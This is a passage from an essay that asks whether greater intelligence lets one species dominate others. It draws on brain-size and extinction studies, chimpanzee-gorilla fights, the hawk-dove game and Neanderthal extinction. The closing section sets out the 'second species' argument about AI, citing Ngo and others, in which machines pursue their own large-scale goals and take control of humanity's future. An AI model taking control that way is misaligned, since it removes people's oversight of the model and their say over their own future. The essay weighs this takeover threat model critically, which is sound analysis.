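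Species with larger brains tended to have longer gestation and later weaning, and both traits were linked to a worse Red List category. In one version of the analysis, risk rose by 0.49 for each unit of gestation length and by 0.51 for each unit of weaning age, with the traits on a logarithmic scale. Brain size had no clear effect of its own, with an estimate of 0.41 and a plausible range of −1.07 to 2.11. Among primates, however, larger brains were linked to higher risk even after the analysis accounted for slow breeding.

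An experiment supports the idea that large brains have drawbacks. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite work in which guppies bred for large brains had 19 per cent fewer young than guppies bred for small ones, but survived better when they lived with predators. Primates seem to face a similar trade-off. According to *Slowly but Surely*, larger-brained species start breeding later, but more of their young survive.

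Slow breeding works well only while few adults die. When hunters or farmers start killing adults, the species cannot breed faster to replace them. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* found that larger-brained mammals there were at greater risk from both hunting and farming.

In the deeper past, by contrast, larger brains seem to have helped mammals survive, though less than a simple comparison suggests. Dembitzer and colleagues compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, among them giant sloths and the armoured glyptodonts. The living species had brains 83 per cent larger for their body size before any adjustment for ancestry. The difference fell to 53 per cent when the researchers accounted for each species' order, and to 14 per cent when they accounted for the whole family tree. Much of the raw difference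 therefore arose because entire groups with small brains lost their large members, and those groups may have had other weaknesses.

Eric Abelson found that larger brains protected most carnivores from extinction over 40 million years, though not the largest tenth of species (University of Texas at Austin, *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*). But in an earlier study of several hundred living mammals, he found that larger-brained species were more likely to be endangered (Stanford University, *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*). He explains the difference by saying that humans have changed what drives species extinct.

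That can't be quite right, because human hunters probably helped to kill off many of the animals in Dembitzer and colleagues' sample, and large brains seem to have been an advantage then. Perhaps a flexible animal could learn to avoid hunters, but learning can't restore a felled forest. The most vulnerable small-brained giants also died out in those earlier extinctions, so they are missing from any count of living species.

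### Chimpanzees against gorillas

Researchers in Gabon twice saw chimpanzees fight gorillas, a rare observation of one ape species attacking another. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees on gorillas in the wild* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes a community of about 45 chimpanzees in Loango National Park. Between 2014 and 2018, the researchers saw its members meet gorillas nine times, always peacefully. The two species fed in the same tree twice.

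On 6 February 2019, 18 chimpanzees from a party of 27 came upon about five gorillas in a thicket. The silverback, the group's adult male, charged and knocked an adolescent female chimpanzee into the air. About nine males and at least one female then surrounded him, jumped on him and hit him until he and his group retreated some 30 metres. The chimpanzees had taken a gorilla infant, which died while they held it. On 11 December, 27 chimpanzees found seven gorillas in a tree. The silverback climbed down and fled within about ten minutes, and four male chimpanzees chased a mother through the branches until she lost her infant. A female chimpanzee ate most of its body.

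The attacks differed from ordinary hunts because the chimpanzees screamed and displayed long before they killed anything, and most of them ignored the meat. Competition for food is a plausible motive, since the diets of the two species overlap by 60 to 80 per cent at Loango and two similar sites, and both attacks came when fruit was scarce. Both also took place near the edge of the chimpanzees' territory, around the time of a patrol, so the chimpanzees may have treated the gorillas as they treat neighbouring chimpanzees.

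Intelligence is a poor explanation for the chimpanzees' win. Nobody has shown that they are much cleverer than gorillas, which have slightly more nerve cells in the cortex. Group size explains the result better. Southern and colleagues note that in fights between species the larger animal usually wins, unless the smaller one attacks in a group, as when hyenas kill lions or wolves kill black bears. A gorilla group has few adult males, and at Loango the single silverback faced many opponents at once. He may also have fled the second fight partly because he was not used to the human observers.

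Two dead infants don't amount to displacement, either. Gorillas still slightly outnumber chimpanzees in that part of the park.

### Rats, crop insects and microbes

Fast breeding can make up for a lack of intelligence. Suppose people kill 90 per cent of the rats in a town and 90 per cent of the chimpanzees in a forest, and then stop. If the rats double in number every two months, they recover in less than seven months. If the chimpanzees increase by 2 per cent a year, they need about 116 years.

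Fast breeding also speeds up evolution. Warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, came into use as a rat poison around 1950, and by 1958 some rats in Scotland could survive it. Rats are fairly clever and tend to be wary of new food, but this defence came from a gene that a few rats happened to carry, and their descendants replaced the rats without it.

The western corn rootworm, an American beetle, overcame crop rotation, which had controlled it for decades. The beetle laid its eggs in maize fields, and its larvae had to eat maize roots when they hatched the following year. Farmers planted soybeans every other year so that the larvae would starve. By the mid-1990s, many beetles in Illinois were laying their eggs in soybean fields, which would be maize fields when the eggs hatched. The beetles didn't have to understand crop rotation for this to happen, because those that were less choosy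 about where they laid their eggs left more young.

Moths compete with people for food on a large scale. The fall armyworm, the caterpillar of an American moth, was first reported in West Africa in 2016. A year later the agricultural organisation CABI estimated that, without control, it could reduce the maize harvest of twelve African countries by 8 to 21 million tonnes a year. Elephants ruin individual farmers but destroy far less food overall. Serge Savary and colleagues estimated in 2019 that pests and diseases destroy 17 to 30 per cent of the harvest of each of the world's five main food crops.

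Potato blight, a microscopic water mould, came close to being a competitive threat to one country, Ireland. It destroyed most of the country's potatoes in the late 1840s. About a million people died and at least as many emigrated. Ireland was still exporting other food, so political decisions caused many of the deaths, but there would have been no famine without the mould.

Microbes that infect people are parasites more than competitors, but they show the same ability to overcome human efforts to control them. In 2016 Michael Baym and colleagues let bacteria spread across a giant dish with bands of increasingly concentrated antibiotic. In about ten days the bacteria evolved to grow in around 1,000 times the dose that had stopped their ancestors. A large international study published in 2022 attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

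People sometimes win these contests outright through foresight. Vaccination campaigns had wiped out smallpox in the wild by 1977, helped by the virus having no host other than humans. People have also increased harvests faster than insects have reduced them, so pests destroy a great deal of food without shrinking the human population.

Among the species that people have tried hardest to get rid of, the cleverest have generally fared worst. People have driven wolves and great apes out of much of their former range, while rats, beetles and bacteria remain. But wolves and great apes are also large, fairly few and slow to breed, which made them the easiest to defeat. Human victories over clever animals are therefore weak evidence that intelligence decides such conflicts.

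### The hawk-dove game

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price published a mathematical account of why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. The best-known version is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for something worth V to each. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured animal loses C. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, and two doves share the prize or take turns.

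With V = 2 and C = 10, two hawks each get (2 − 10)/2 = −4 on average. The table shows the average result of each choice for an animal.

| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the share of hawks in a population. A hawk's average payoff is −4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 6p, and a dove's is 1 − p. If 10 per cent are hawks, hawks average 1.4 and doves 0.9, so hawks leave more young and become more common. If 30 per cent are hawks, they average 0.2 and doves 0.7, so hawks become rarer. The payoffs are equal at p = 0.2. In general, if V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury, the stable share of hawks is V/C whenever C is greater than V. Here it is 2/10, or 20 per cent.

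At that point only 4 per cent of meetings are between two hawks, so serious fights are rare. Neither type drives out the other, and hawks gain no more on average than doves. The result depends only on the value of the prize and the harm from injury, and an animal can behave as a hawk or a dove without thinking.

An animal committed to fighting can even beat one that calculates. An animal certain to face a hawk does better to retreat, because 0 is better than −4. If one side will visibly fight whatever happens, a calculating opponent therefore always retreats, and the fighter gets the full prize. A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of two drivers heading towards each other. A driver who has made it impossible to swerve, and has let the other know, will beat a rational opponent. The ants on the whistling thorn are in a similar position, because they attack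 however many of them die, while an elephant can find another tree.

Commitment doesn't reliably help the less intelligent side, though. It fails if the opponent doesn't notice it, and if both sides commit, each gets −4. A clever opponent can also see the value of committing first.

The hawk-dove game fits conflicts within a species better than conflicts between species. The 20 per cent result assumes a single population whose members meet each other. If the hawks and doves of one species meet only those of another, the mixture is unstable, and one species ends up all hawks and the other all doves. The starting shares alone can determine which species becomes the hawks, so one species could always give way to another of equal strength and intelligence.

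Real opponents are also rarely equal. If one side wins a fight with probability w, fighting brings it wV − (1 − w)C on average, which is better than retreating only if w is greater than C/(V + C). With the same numbers, this threshold is 10/12, or about 83 per cent. A farmer with a rifle who wins 99 per cent of fights gains an average of 1.88 from each, and has no reason to retreat. Intelligence matters a great deal if it leads to a weapon like that, because the weapon changes the payoffs. Much human pressure on other species, such as clearing forests, involves no confrontation, so the hawk–dove game does not describe it.

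### A threshold, or something other than intelligence

The animal evidence shows that the cleverer species does not always win. That leaves two main explanations for human dominance. Intelligence may bring dominance only above a certain level, which humans alone have reached, or human dominance may depend mainly on something else, such as accumulated knowledge or cooperation.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* favours a threshold, a qualitative divide between humans and other animals. The comments beneath it propose several. One is the ability to make weapons better than any other animal's natural ones. Below that level, a large brain would use energy without deciding many fights, while above it even a bow and arrow would make a decisive difference. Other proposals are stored food and knowledge that lasts from one generation to the next. This variety is a problem, because a threshold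 defined only as whatever level humans have passed explains nothing.

Gregg (2022), in *What's so great about human intelligence?*, doubts that human-like thinking is much of an advantage at any level. He points out that most animals manage well without understanding causes, and that human causal reasoning has produced weapons of mass destruction. He may be right that intelligence is a doubtful route to long-term survival. But a species can manage well without being dominant, and those weapons are evidence of human power as well as danger.

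Both explanations predict little connection between intelligence and dominance among other animals, so the examples of leopards and moths don't show which is right. They differ on what would happen to a new species with human minds. If intelligence above a threshold is enough, chimpanzees born with human minds would become serious rivals within a few generations, even in small and scattered communities. If accumulated knowledge and cooperation matter more, those chimpanzees would stay weak until they had built up numbers, links between groups and a stock of techniques. Human power should also rise and fall with these factors while brains stay the same. This has happened at least in part. People were far less powerful for most of their history, and the Inuit of north-western Greenland lost the skill of building kayaks without becoming any less intelligent.

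The two explanations may also be parts of a single explanation. In Henrich's model of how skills survive, suppose each learner can learn from 300 people and b is 1. If a typical copy falls short by 6.5, the average skill declines by 0.22 each generation. If slightly better learners reduce the shortfall to 6, the average skill rises by 0.28 each generation. A small gain in intelligence could therefore let a culture build on inventions it would otherwise lose.

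In that case a threshold exists, but it depends on population, because a small, isolated group needs better learners to keep the same skills. The natural test would be a species with brains as large as ours but a smaller, more scattered population, and the Neanderthals nearly fit.

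## Rival human species in the past, and possible rivals to come

When *Homo sapiens* met the Neanderthals, neither species had nearly as much power over other animals as people have now. For most of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, human ancestors were uncommon, and other animals ate them. The skull of the Taung child, a young upright-walking ape that lived in South Africa more than two million years ago, has damage around the eye sockets like that left by eagles on monkeys. A skull fragment from the South African cave of Swartkrans has two holes that match a leopard's lower canine teeth. In 2025 Marina Vegara-Riquelme and colleagues used image-recognition software to examine tooth marks on two *Homo habilis* fossils from Tanzania, about 1.8 million years old, and concluded that leopards had probably made them. The leopards may have scavenged the bodies rather than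 killed them, but these early humans were evidently not keeping leopards away.

Human ancestors were also few in number. Central African chimpanzees carry more genetic variation than all living people, which suggests that human ancestors had a smaller breeding population than chimpanzees did for a long time. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues estimated from modern genomes that only about 1,280 breeding adults remained around 900,000 years ago, and that numbers stayed that low for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists doubt that this crash happened, or that it was so severe.

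### How people became powerful

Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, describes early *Homo* as physically weak compared with its predators and competitors, without fangs or claws, and slow at running and climbing. Most of the dates in the table come from his work.

| Years ago | Development |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | oldest known stone tools |
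| 1.8 million | *Homo* outside Africa |
| 1.6 to 1.5 million | signs of occasional fire use in East Africa |
| 400,000 | fire-making in England |
| 300,000 or 200,000 | wooden spears at Schöningen, Germany |
| 185,000 | *Homo sapiens* outside Africa |
| 50,000 to 10,000 | loss of most large animals in Australia and the Americas |
| 12,500 | farming |
| 5,500 | writing |

Using fire is easier than making it, since lightning starts fires that people can keep going. The English date comes from Barnham in Suffolk. Rob Davis and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had found burnt ground there, along with pieces of iron pyrite, which sparks when struck with flint. Weber dates the Schöningen spears to about 300,000 years ago, but in 2025 Jarod Hutson and colleagues revised the figure to about 200,000. A person can throw such a spear from beyond a predator's reach, whereas a chimpanzee has to get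 close to bite. Small stone points from South Africa suggest that people had bows by about 60,000 years ago.

Brains reached their modern size long before most of this power existed. In the measurements Weber collected from 193 fossil skulls, brain volume averaged 454 millilitres for species before *Homo*, 1,012 for early and middle *Homo*, and 1,443 for Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils are about 315,000 years old. Weber argues that brains and culture advanced together, but he could not calculate a correlation between them because, as he says, nobody has a scale for cultural complexity. The correlation he does calculate, 0.84, is between brain size and date. Two things that both increase over time will appear linked whether or not one causes the other. The link disappears in the last 12,500 years, when human power grew enormously while brains, if anything,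 shrank slightly.

### Whether early people had more power than chimpanzees

The writer David Chapman concludes from this delay that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". The passage, from his book *Better without AI*, is quoted in a comment beneath *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. He thinks the technologies that made a difference began to build up only a few thousand years ago, through cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence. He adds that the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't depend on cleverer brains either.

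Another commenter replies that this kind of argument badly underestimates hunter-gatherers. Early *Homo sapiens* already depended on cooking, grinding and other food preparation that each generation had to learn from the last. They also lived in places where chimpanzees could not survive the winter.

The loss of large animals is the best evidence that hunter-gatherers had unusual power. In 2004 Anthony Barnosky and colleagues counted how many genera (groups of closely related species) of animals heavier than 44 kilograms had disappeared from each continent. Australia had lost 88 per cent, South America 83 per cent and North America 72 per cent, but Africa only 18 per cent. The losses came at different times on different continents, often within a few thousand years of people arriving. African animals had lived beside armed hunters for far longer, so they had had time to become wary of them.

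The climate also changed, especially at the end of the last ice age, and archaeologists have found few places in the Americas where people killed the extinct species. The arrival of people is also hard to date. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* describes a simulation, modelled loosely on North America, in which hunters arrive and wipe out a single prey species. The first settlers would have been few and left few traces, so the oldest known campsite may date from long after they arrived. Hunting is built into the simulation as the cause of the extinction, so the results can't be evidence that hunting caused the real ones. The evidence is clearer in New Zealand, where the moas, large flightless birds, had survived every earlier change of climate but disappeared within about two centuries of the Polynesians' arrival around 1300.

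Chimpanzees can overhunt too. At Ngogo in Uganda, the number of red colobus monkeys fell by almost 90 per cent between 1975 and 2007, and researchers think chimpanzee hunting was the main cause. But the chimpanzees overhunted one kind of prey in one patch of forest, while people overhunted animals as different as giant kangaroos and mammoths on several continents.

These people were few. If five million were alive just before farming began and weighed 50 kilograms each, they weighed 250,000 tonnes in total, or about 0.2 per cent of the 120 million tonnes of land mammals that had existed 100,000 years ago. Chapman is right that most human power is very recent, if power means numbers, land and energy. But his comparison with chimpanzees is wrong for at least the last 50,000 years. It is more defensible for the first 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, when people hunted large animals but lived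 at low densities and had not yet settled permanently far beyond Africa.

### Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* compared

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* dates the main expansion of *Homo sapiens* into Europe to about 50,000 years ago. The two species hunted many of the same animals and wanted the same shelters, so they are the best available example of competition between two highly intelligent species.

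Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had brains of about the same size. Weber reports that Neanderthals before 75,000 years ago had smaller brains on average than *Homo sapiens* of the time, but that later Neanderthals' brains were about as large. Some Neanderthals had brains of 1,600 to 1,700 millilitres, according to *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025). *Homo sapiens* had developed a rounder skull by about 100,000 years ago, with a relatively larger parietal lobe (the upper back part of the brain), while the Neanderthal skull stayed long and low. Nobody knows how this difference in shape affected their thinking.

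Neanderthals made complex things. They glued stone points to handles with tar from birch bark. About 176,000 years ago, early Neanderthals arranged material in rings deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France. In Germany, somebody, probably a Neanderthal, engraved a pattern on the toe bone of a giant deer 51,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* brought far more such work to Europe, including figurines and musical instruments by about 42,000 years ago. But the African ancestors of these *Homo sapiens* had left little comparable art for most of their history, so its rarity among Neanderthals isn't good evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

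Population size was a larger difference. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) describes the complete genome of a Neanderthal from Goyet, Belgium, who lived about 45,000 years ago. The two copies of the genome, one from each parent, differed at about 1.5 in every 10,000 positions. People today have several times as many differences, which implies that Neanderthals had a much smaller breeding population over the long run.

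The evidence about ties between groups is mixed. Weber cites an estimate that *Homo sapiens* lived in larger groups than Neanderthals did, but it is indirect, inferred from the relationship between brain size and group size in other primates. At Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia, earlier work had found close relatives living together and low genetic diversity, as one would expect in an isolated group. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found a different pattern in DNA from 27 later Neanderthals in Belgium and France. Those they could test for kinship included no close relatives, and the Goyet genome lacked the long identical stretches that appear when close relatives have children. These western Neanderthals probably belonged to a connected regional population. The Goyet remains can't show what a normal group looked like, though, since other people had butchered and probably eaten them.

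### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals died out between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, according to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*. The paper groups the proposed causes into small populations, the environment, competition and interbreeding. Several of these could have acted together.

Late Neanderthal fossils are hard to date exactly because they are near the age limit of radiocarbon dating, where a little modern carbon makes a bone seem much younger. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026), Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues suspect that varnish made one Goyet fossil appear to be about 37,000 years old. *Homo sapiens* had reached north-western Europe by about 47,000 years ago, so they probably shared the region with Neanderthals for several thousand years.

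**Climate.** Neanderthals had survived a severe cold period before their final decline. Fotiadou and colleagues compared mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, from Neanderthals across Europe. All but two of the 22 late Neanderthals belonged to a single lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. Archaeological sites from around that time cluster in southern France. The researchers infer that cold weather reduced the Neanderthals to a refuge there, from which they spread back across Europe. Their numbers fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached a low around 42,000 years ago.

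Researchers disagree about how much habitable land Neanderthals had. Fotiadou and colleagues find that the area with a suitable climate shrank to a low point around 65,000 years ago. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that suitable territory stayed the same or grew while the population fell, and suggests that scattered groups could not reach the better land or exchange members. For Iberia, *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* notes that climate is decisive both in accounts where Neanderthals disappeared early and in those where some survived in refuges. Cold alone does not fully explain their disappearance, because they recovered from the earlier cold period, when they were the only humans in Europe.

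A small population can die out through bad luck, such as several years with few births, or through inbreeding. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues used simulations to show that such effects might have been enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct without any competition. Newer DNA evidence weakens the inbreeding part of this explanation, because Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that harmful mutations had not built up in late Neanderthals compared with earlier ones. Benjamin Peter, one of the team, said that this population "does not seem to be dying out" (Day 2026, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*).

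This doesn't contradict the crash that Fotiadou and colleagues found. The two best late genomes come from Neanderthals who lived around 45,000 years ago, just before the crash began, so they can't show its effects. In *Ancient DNA Reveals a Genetic Surprise in The Last Neanderthals* (Cockerill, 2026), Bossoms Mesa says the results do not rule out "demographic vulnerability". A healthy but sparse population could still have collapsed within a hundred generations.

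Newcomers can also absorb a small population by interbreeding with it, even if no one loses a fight or goes hungry. Suppose that in each generation 1 per cent of the parents in a Neanderthal population are newly arrived *Homo sapiens*. After t generations, the Neanderthal share of the ancestry is 0.99 to the power t. It falls to 37 per cent after 100 generations and below 5 per cent after 300, or about 7,500 years.

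Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* certainly interbred. All 13 *Homo sapiens* from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago and whose genomes researchers have read had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. But if the Neanderthals had disappeared because interbreeding absorbed them into *Homo sapiens*, the last of them should have carried a good deal of *Homo sapiens* DNA. Geneticists have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none shows recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry, perhaps because children of mixed parentage grew up mainly in *Homo sapiens* groups. Absorption may have played a part elsewhere, but it is a poor explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance from Belgium and France.

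Competitive exclusion can eliminate a species without any violence. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* points out that nobody has found good evidence of direct fighting between Neanderthals and modern humans. A slight disadvantage would have been enough to eliminate the Neanderthals. If a population of 10,000 shrank by 5 per cent each generation, it would be gone after about 180 generations, or 4,500 years, and people living through the decline might not have noticed anything unusual.

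Recent simulations support a role for competition. According to ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026), a team led by the University of Cantabria concluded that the expansion of *Homo sapiens* contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, and that ties between Neanderthal groups had helped them survive environmental change. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026), which seems to describe the same study, reports that climate rarely drove the simulated Neanderthals to extinction unless the incoming *Homo sapiens* became numerous. The runs covered the period from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago. The researchers grouped them by outcome, and Neanderthals died out in 98.2 per cent of the 12,982 runs in the largest group. That percentage depends on the range of conditions the researchers chose to simulate, so it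 is not the probability of extinction that real Neanderthals faced.

Neanderthals most likely died out because a larger, growing *Homo sapiens* population took food and land from them when they were already thinly spread and vulnerable to bad weather. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, but this didn't protect them. *Homo sapiens* may still have been cleverer in ways that skulls and tools don't reveal, which could be why they were more numerous.

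### A model that makes *Homo sapiens* more cooperative

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles discuss a mathematical model that seems to identify the missing difference between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. It estimates that *Homo sapiens* spent 40 per cent of their problem-solving time working with others, and Neanderthals only 20 per cent.

The model follows females who divide their energy between growing a brain, ovarian follicles (which determine fertility) and the rest of the body. A larger brain can learn more skills, and skills bring in more energy. A female uses her skills to meet challenges alone, with a partner, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The modellers tried different mixtures of these challenges and, for each species, kept the one that produced adults closest to it in brain and body size. The best-fitting mixture for *Homo sapiens* was 60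 per cent alone, 30 per cent with a partner and 10 per cent in competition between pairs. For Neanderthals it was 80 per cent alone and 20 per cent with a partner.

The modellers inferred the figures of 40 and 20 per cent from brain and body size, not from observed behaviour. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say they know of no data to test the figures against, although they think the figures fit other evidence that *Homo sapiens* built more complex social networks. For simplicity, the model assumes that females reproduce by cloning themselves, that the chance of survival is the same at every age, and that the mixture of challenges never changes during life. In the model, the Neanderthal brain reaches its final size much earlier than it does in the fossils. Most importantly, nobody has yet compared the model with rivals that might fit the same skulls without any difference in cooperation.

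The model is also hard to reconcile with the idea that cooperation made human brains large. In it, having partners leads to smaller brains, because each partner can rely on the other's skills. Brains become larger when individuals face hard problems alone and can keep learning useful things for longer, as they could in a society with accumulated knowledge. Because adult skill in the model is proportional to brain mass, the model implies that Neanderthals were individually at least as skilled as the *Homo sapiens* who replaced them.

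### How fast another species could catch up

To become a rival, a living species would have to change its genes, its culture or both. As a rough guide, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles allow 500 generations for a new mutation to spread through a whole population. A chimpanzee generation is about 25 years, so this would take about 12,500 years, roughly as long as people have been farming.

The real time depends on how useful the mutation is. If each copy of a gene increases an animal's number of surviving young by a fraction s, the gene takes roughly

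(2/s) × ln(2N) generations

to spread through a well-mixed population of N animals. For 400,000 chimpanzees, ln(2N) is about 13.6. A gene with an advantage of 5 per cent would need about 540 generations, or 13,600 years, while one with an advantage of 1 per cent would need about 68,000 years. Many genes can spread at the same time, so a hundred changes need not take a hundred times as long. But chimpanzees live in separate populations that rarely exchange members, which slows the process down.

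Fossil skulls show that human brains grew by about 1,000 millilitres in two million years, or half a millilitre every thousand years. That is fast for evolution, but a chimpanzee lineage that matched it would gain only about six millilitres in 12,500 years.

Culture can change within a lifetime. The chimpanzees in Zambia learned to work the peanut box in two months. But human culture builds up far faster. In one chimpanzee generation, from 1944 to 1969, people went from launching the first rocket to reach space to landing on the Moon. Chimpanzees would therefore have to catch up with a species that is advancing faster than they are.

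### Apes that learned human symbols

People could try to speed things up by teaching apes, as psychologists did for much of the twentieth century. In the 1940s and 1950s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home, and after years of coaching she could say about four words. Allen and Beatrix Gardner then tried sign language, which is physically easier for chimpanzees than speech. Their chimpanzee Washoe learned more than 100 signs.

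Herbert Terrace expected his own chimpanzee, Nim, to go further. Nim learned about 125 signs, but when Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying what his teacher had just signed. Nim's combinations also didn't grow longer as a child's sentences do. His longest was a request for an orange that had 16 signs, only five of them different.

The bonobo Kanzi did better at understanding speech. In a test with 660 spoken requests, he responded correctly to 72 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. But the girl went on to speak in full sentences, while nearly everything Kanzi produced with his symbols was a request. A study published in 2026, the year after he died, found that he could also keep track of pretend objects. When an experimenter pretended to pour juice into two cups and then to empty one, Kanzi pointed to the cup with the imaginary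 juice about two thirds of the time.

Loulis, whom Washoe adopted, may be the most relevant ape to the question of whether apes could catch up with humans. His keepers used only a few signs near him, but he still picked up about 50, presumably from Washoe and the other signing chimpanzees. A symbol system thus passed from one ape to another, but the chimpanzees lived in captivity with people who had started the tradition, and they didn't develop it into anything more complex. After decades of work, no project has produced apes that explain a technique to one another or invent a large vocabulary of their own.

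### Human genes in mice and monkeys

Researchers have also put human versions of genes into other animals, usually to learn how the human brain develops. These genes do affect the animals, but only slightly.

- **Macaques.** In 2019 a Chinese team reported adding the human version of MCPH1, a gene involved in brain growth, to rhesus macaques. Eleven transgenic monkeys were produced, of which only five lived long enough for testing. Their brains developed more slowly, as human brains do, and they did better than ordinary macaques on a short-term memory task. Their brains were no larger.
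- **Marmosets.** In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues gave marmoset fetuses ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans. The outer layer of the brain grew larger and began to fold, which is unusual in a marmoset. The team ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.
- **Mice with larger brains.** In 2025 Debra Silver's team at Duke University reported that a human stretch of DNA called HARE5, which increases the activity of a growth gene, made mouse brains about 6.5 per cent larger.
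- **Mice with different calls.** Also in 2025, Robert Darnell's laboratory in New York gave mice the human version of NOVA1, which differs from the Neanderthal version by one building block of the protein. The pups' calls changed, and adult males made more complex calls to females.

In another 2025 experiment, Xiang-Chun Ju and colleagues altered a mouse gene to imitate a change in the gene ADSL that nearly all living people have and Neanderthals lacked. Thirsty female mice with the change got to water more often than their sisters without it. Mouse behavior is only distant evidence about why Neanderthals died out, but the result makes it harder to assume that Neanderthals and modern humans thought exactly alike.

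None of these animals came close to human abilities. If one genetic change could enlarge a chimpanzee's brain by 6.5 per cent, it would take about 19 such changes, compounded, to reach human size. The ape would also need the right brain wiring, a longer childhood, a mother able to give birth to it and enough food to fuel the larger brain. A team that managed all this would have a few captive apes that depended on people for everything, including education.

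### Whether people have closed the route

Human control of land makes it harder for any wild ape to become a rival. A species that relied on culture would need a large, connected population to keep difficult skills, and chimpanzee populations are shrinking and becoming more isolated. In 2019 Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues compared 144 chimpanzee communities and found that the variety of learned behaviours was 88 per cent lower where human impact was greatest than where it was least. They suggest that people disrupt the groups and remove the resources on which traditions depend. Another possible explanation is that chimpanzees near people hide more, so observers see less.

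Living near people can also encourage new behaviour, such as raiding maize at night. But if chimpanzees began to attack farms with weapons, people would notice after the first few raids, hundreds of generations before the animals could endanger humanity. Even if people protected every forest, chimpanzees would be unlikely to evolve into rivals, because protection restores a habitat that already suits them and doesn't favour larger brains or greater skill at copying one another.

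But human control can't explain why no other ape became a rival earlier. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* wonders whether chimpanzees might have built cities if the human line had never existed. People have dominated the forests of equatorial Africa for a few thousand years at most, and chimpanzees lived there for millions of years before that without taking any obvious step toward building cities.

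### If humans vanished

Chimpanzees would benefit if humans disappeared. Forest would grow back over farmland, and a population that grew by 2 per cent a year would double in about 35 years. But chimpanzees would not necessarily become more intelligent as their numbers grew. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection would favour it only if it still helped chimpanzees leave more young.

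Even close relatives of early humans did not always evolve large brains. Weber points out that *Paranthropus*, which walked upright and lived in Africa alongside early *Homo*, kept a brain of about 500 millilitres until at least 1.4 million years ago and instead evolved massive jaws for chewing poor food. Monkeys have lived in South America for more than 30 million years, and some capuchins there crack nuts with stones, but no monkey there has started using fire or farming. In the brain model, too, brains grow to human size only under particular conditions, and they shrink if the ancestors have small bodies.

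On the other hand, large brains have evolved separately in apes, dolphins, elephants and crows, so they are not a one-time accident. There would also be plenty of time, since the human line took six to eight million years to go from an ape to *Homo sapiens*, and the Earth will probably stay habitable for animals for hundreds of millions of years.

The fact that humans evolved is weak evidence of how likely human-level intelligence is to evolve. Any species able to ask the question must already have evolved such intelligence, even if that happens on only one planet in a billion. The failure of such intelligence to evolve independently in South America and elsewhere is better evidence, because people could have existed to observe the outcome either way. It suggests that a successor is unlikely within the next few million years, but it can't rule one out over a hundred million.

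Any successor species would find industry harder to start in some ways, because people have already mined much of the coal and rich ore near the surface. New coal would take many millions of years to form, but the ruins of cities might provide iron and copper for a long time.

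## What the comparison says about intelligent machines

Writers on artificial intelligence usually bring up chimpanzees because of what people have done to them. If a cleverer ape could take control of every other animal's future, they argue, machines cleverer than people might take control of ours. This is the second species argument. The version on AI Impacts comes to this:

1. Humans control the world mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
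2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to theirs, humans will lose control over the future.
3. Artificial intelligence will have such abilities.
4. So humans will lose control over the future.

Russell calls this "the gorilla problem". Bostrom's answer about the off-switch leads to the same conclusion, since he says a superintelligent machine would anticipate threats much better than people do.

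In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to one premise, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans. He concludes, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it as a quick way to convey the worry. The premise assumes that the machines would be more powerful than people, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

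Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) named the argument and gives its fullest version. Ngo claims there is a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, (1) people will build machines much more intelligent than themselves, (2) these machines will pursue large-scale goals on their own, (3) those goals will conflict with human ones, and (4) the machines will end up in control of humanity's future. Ngo judges each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, and is most confident in the first, then the fourth, the third and the second.

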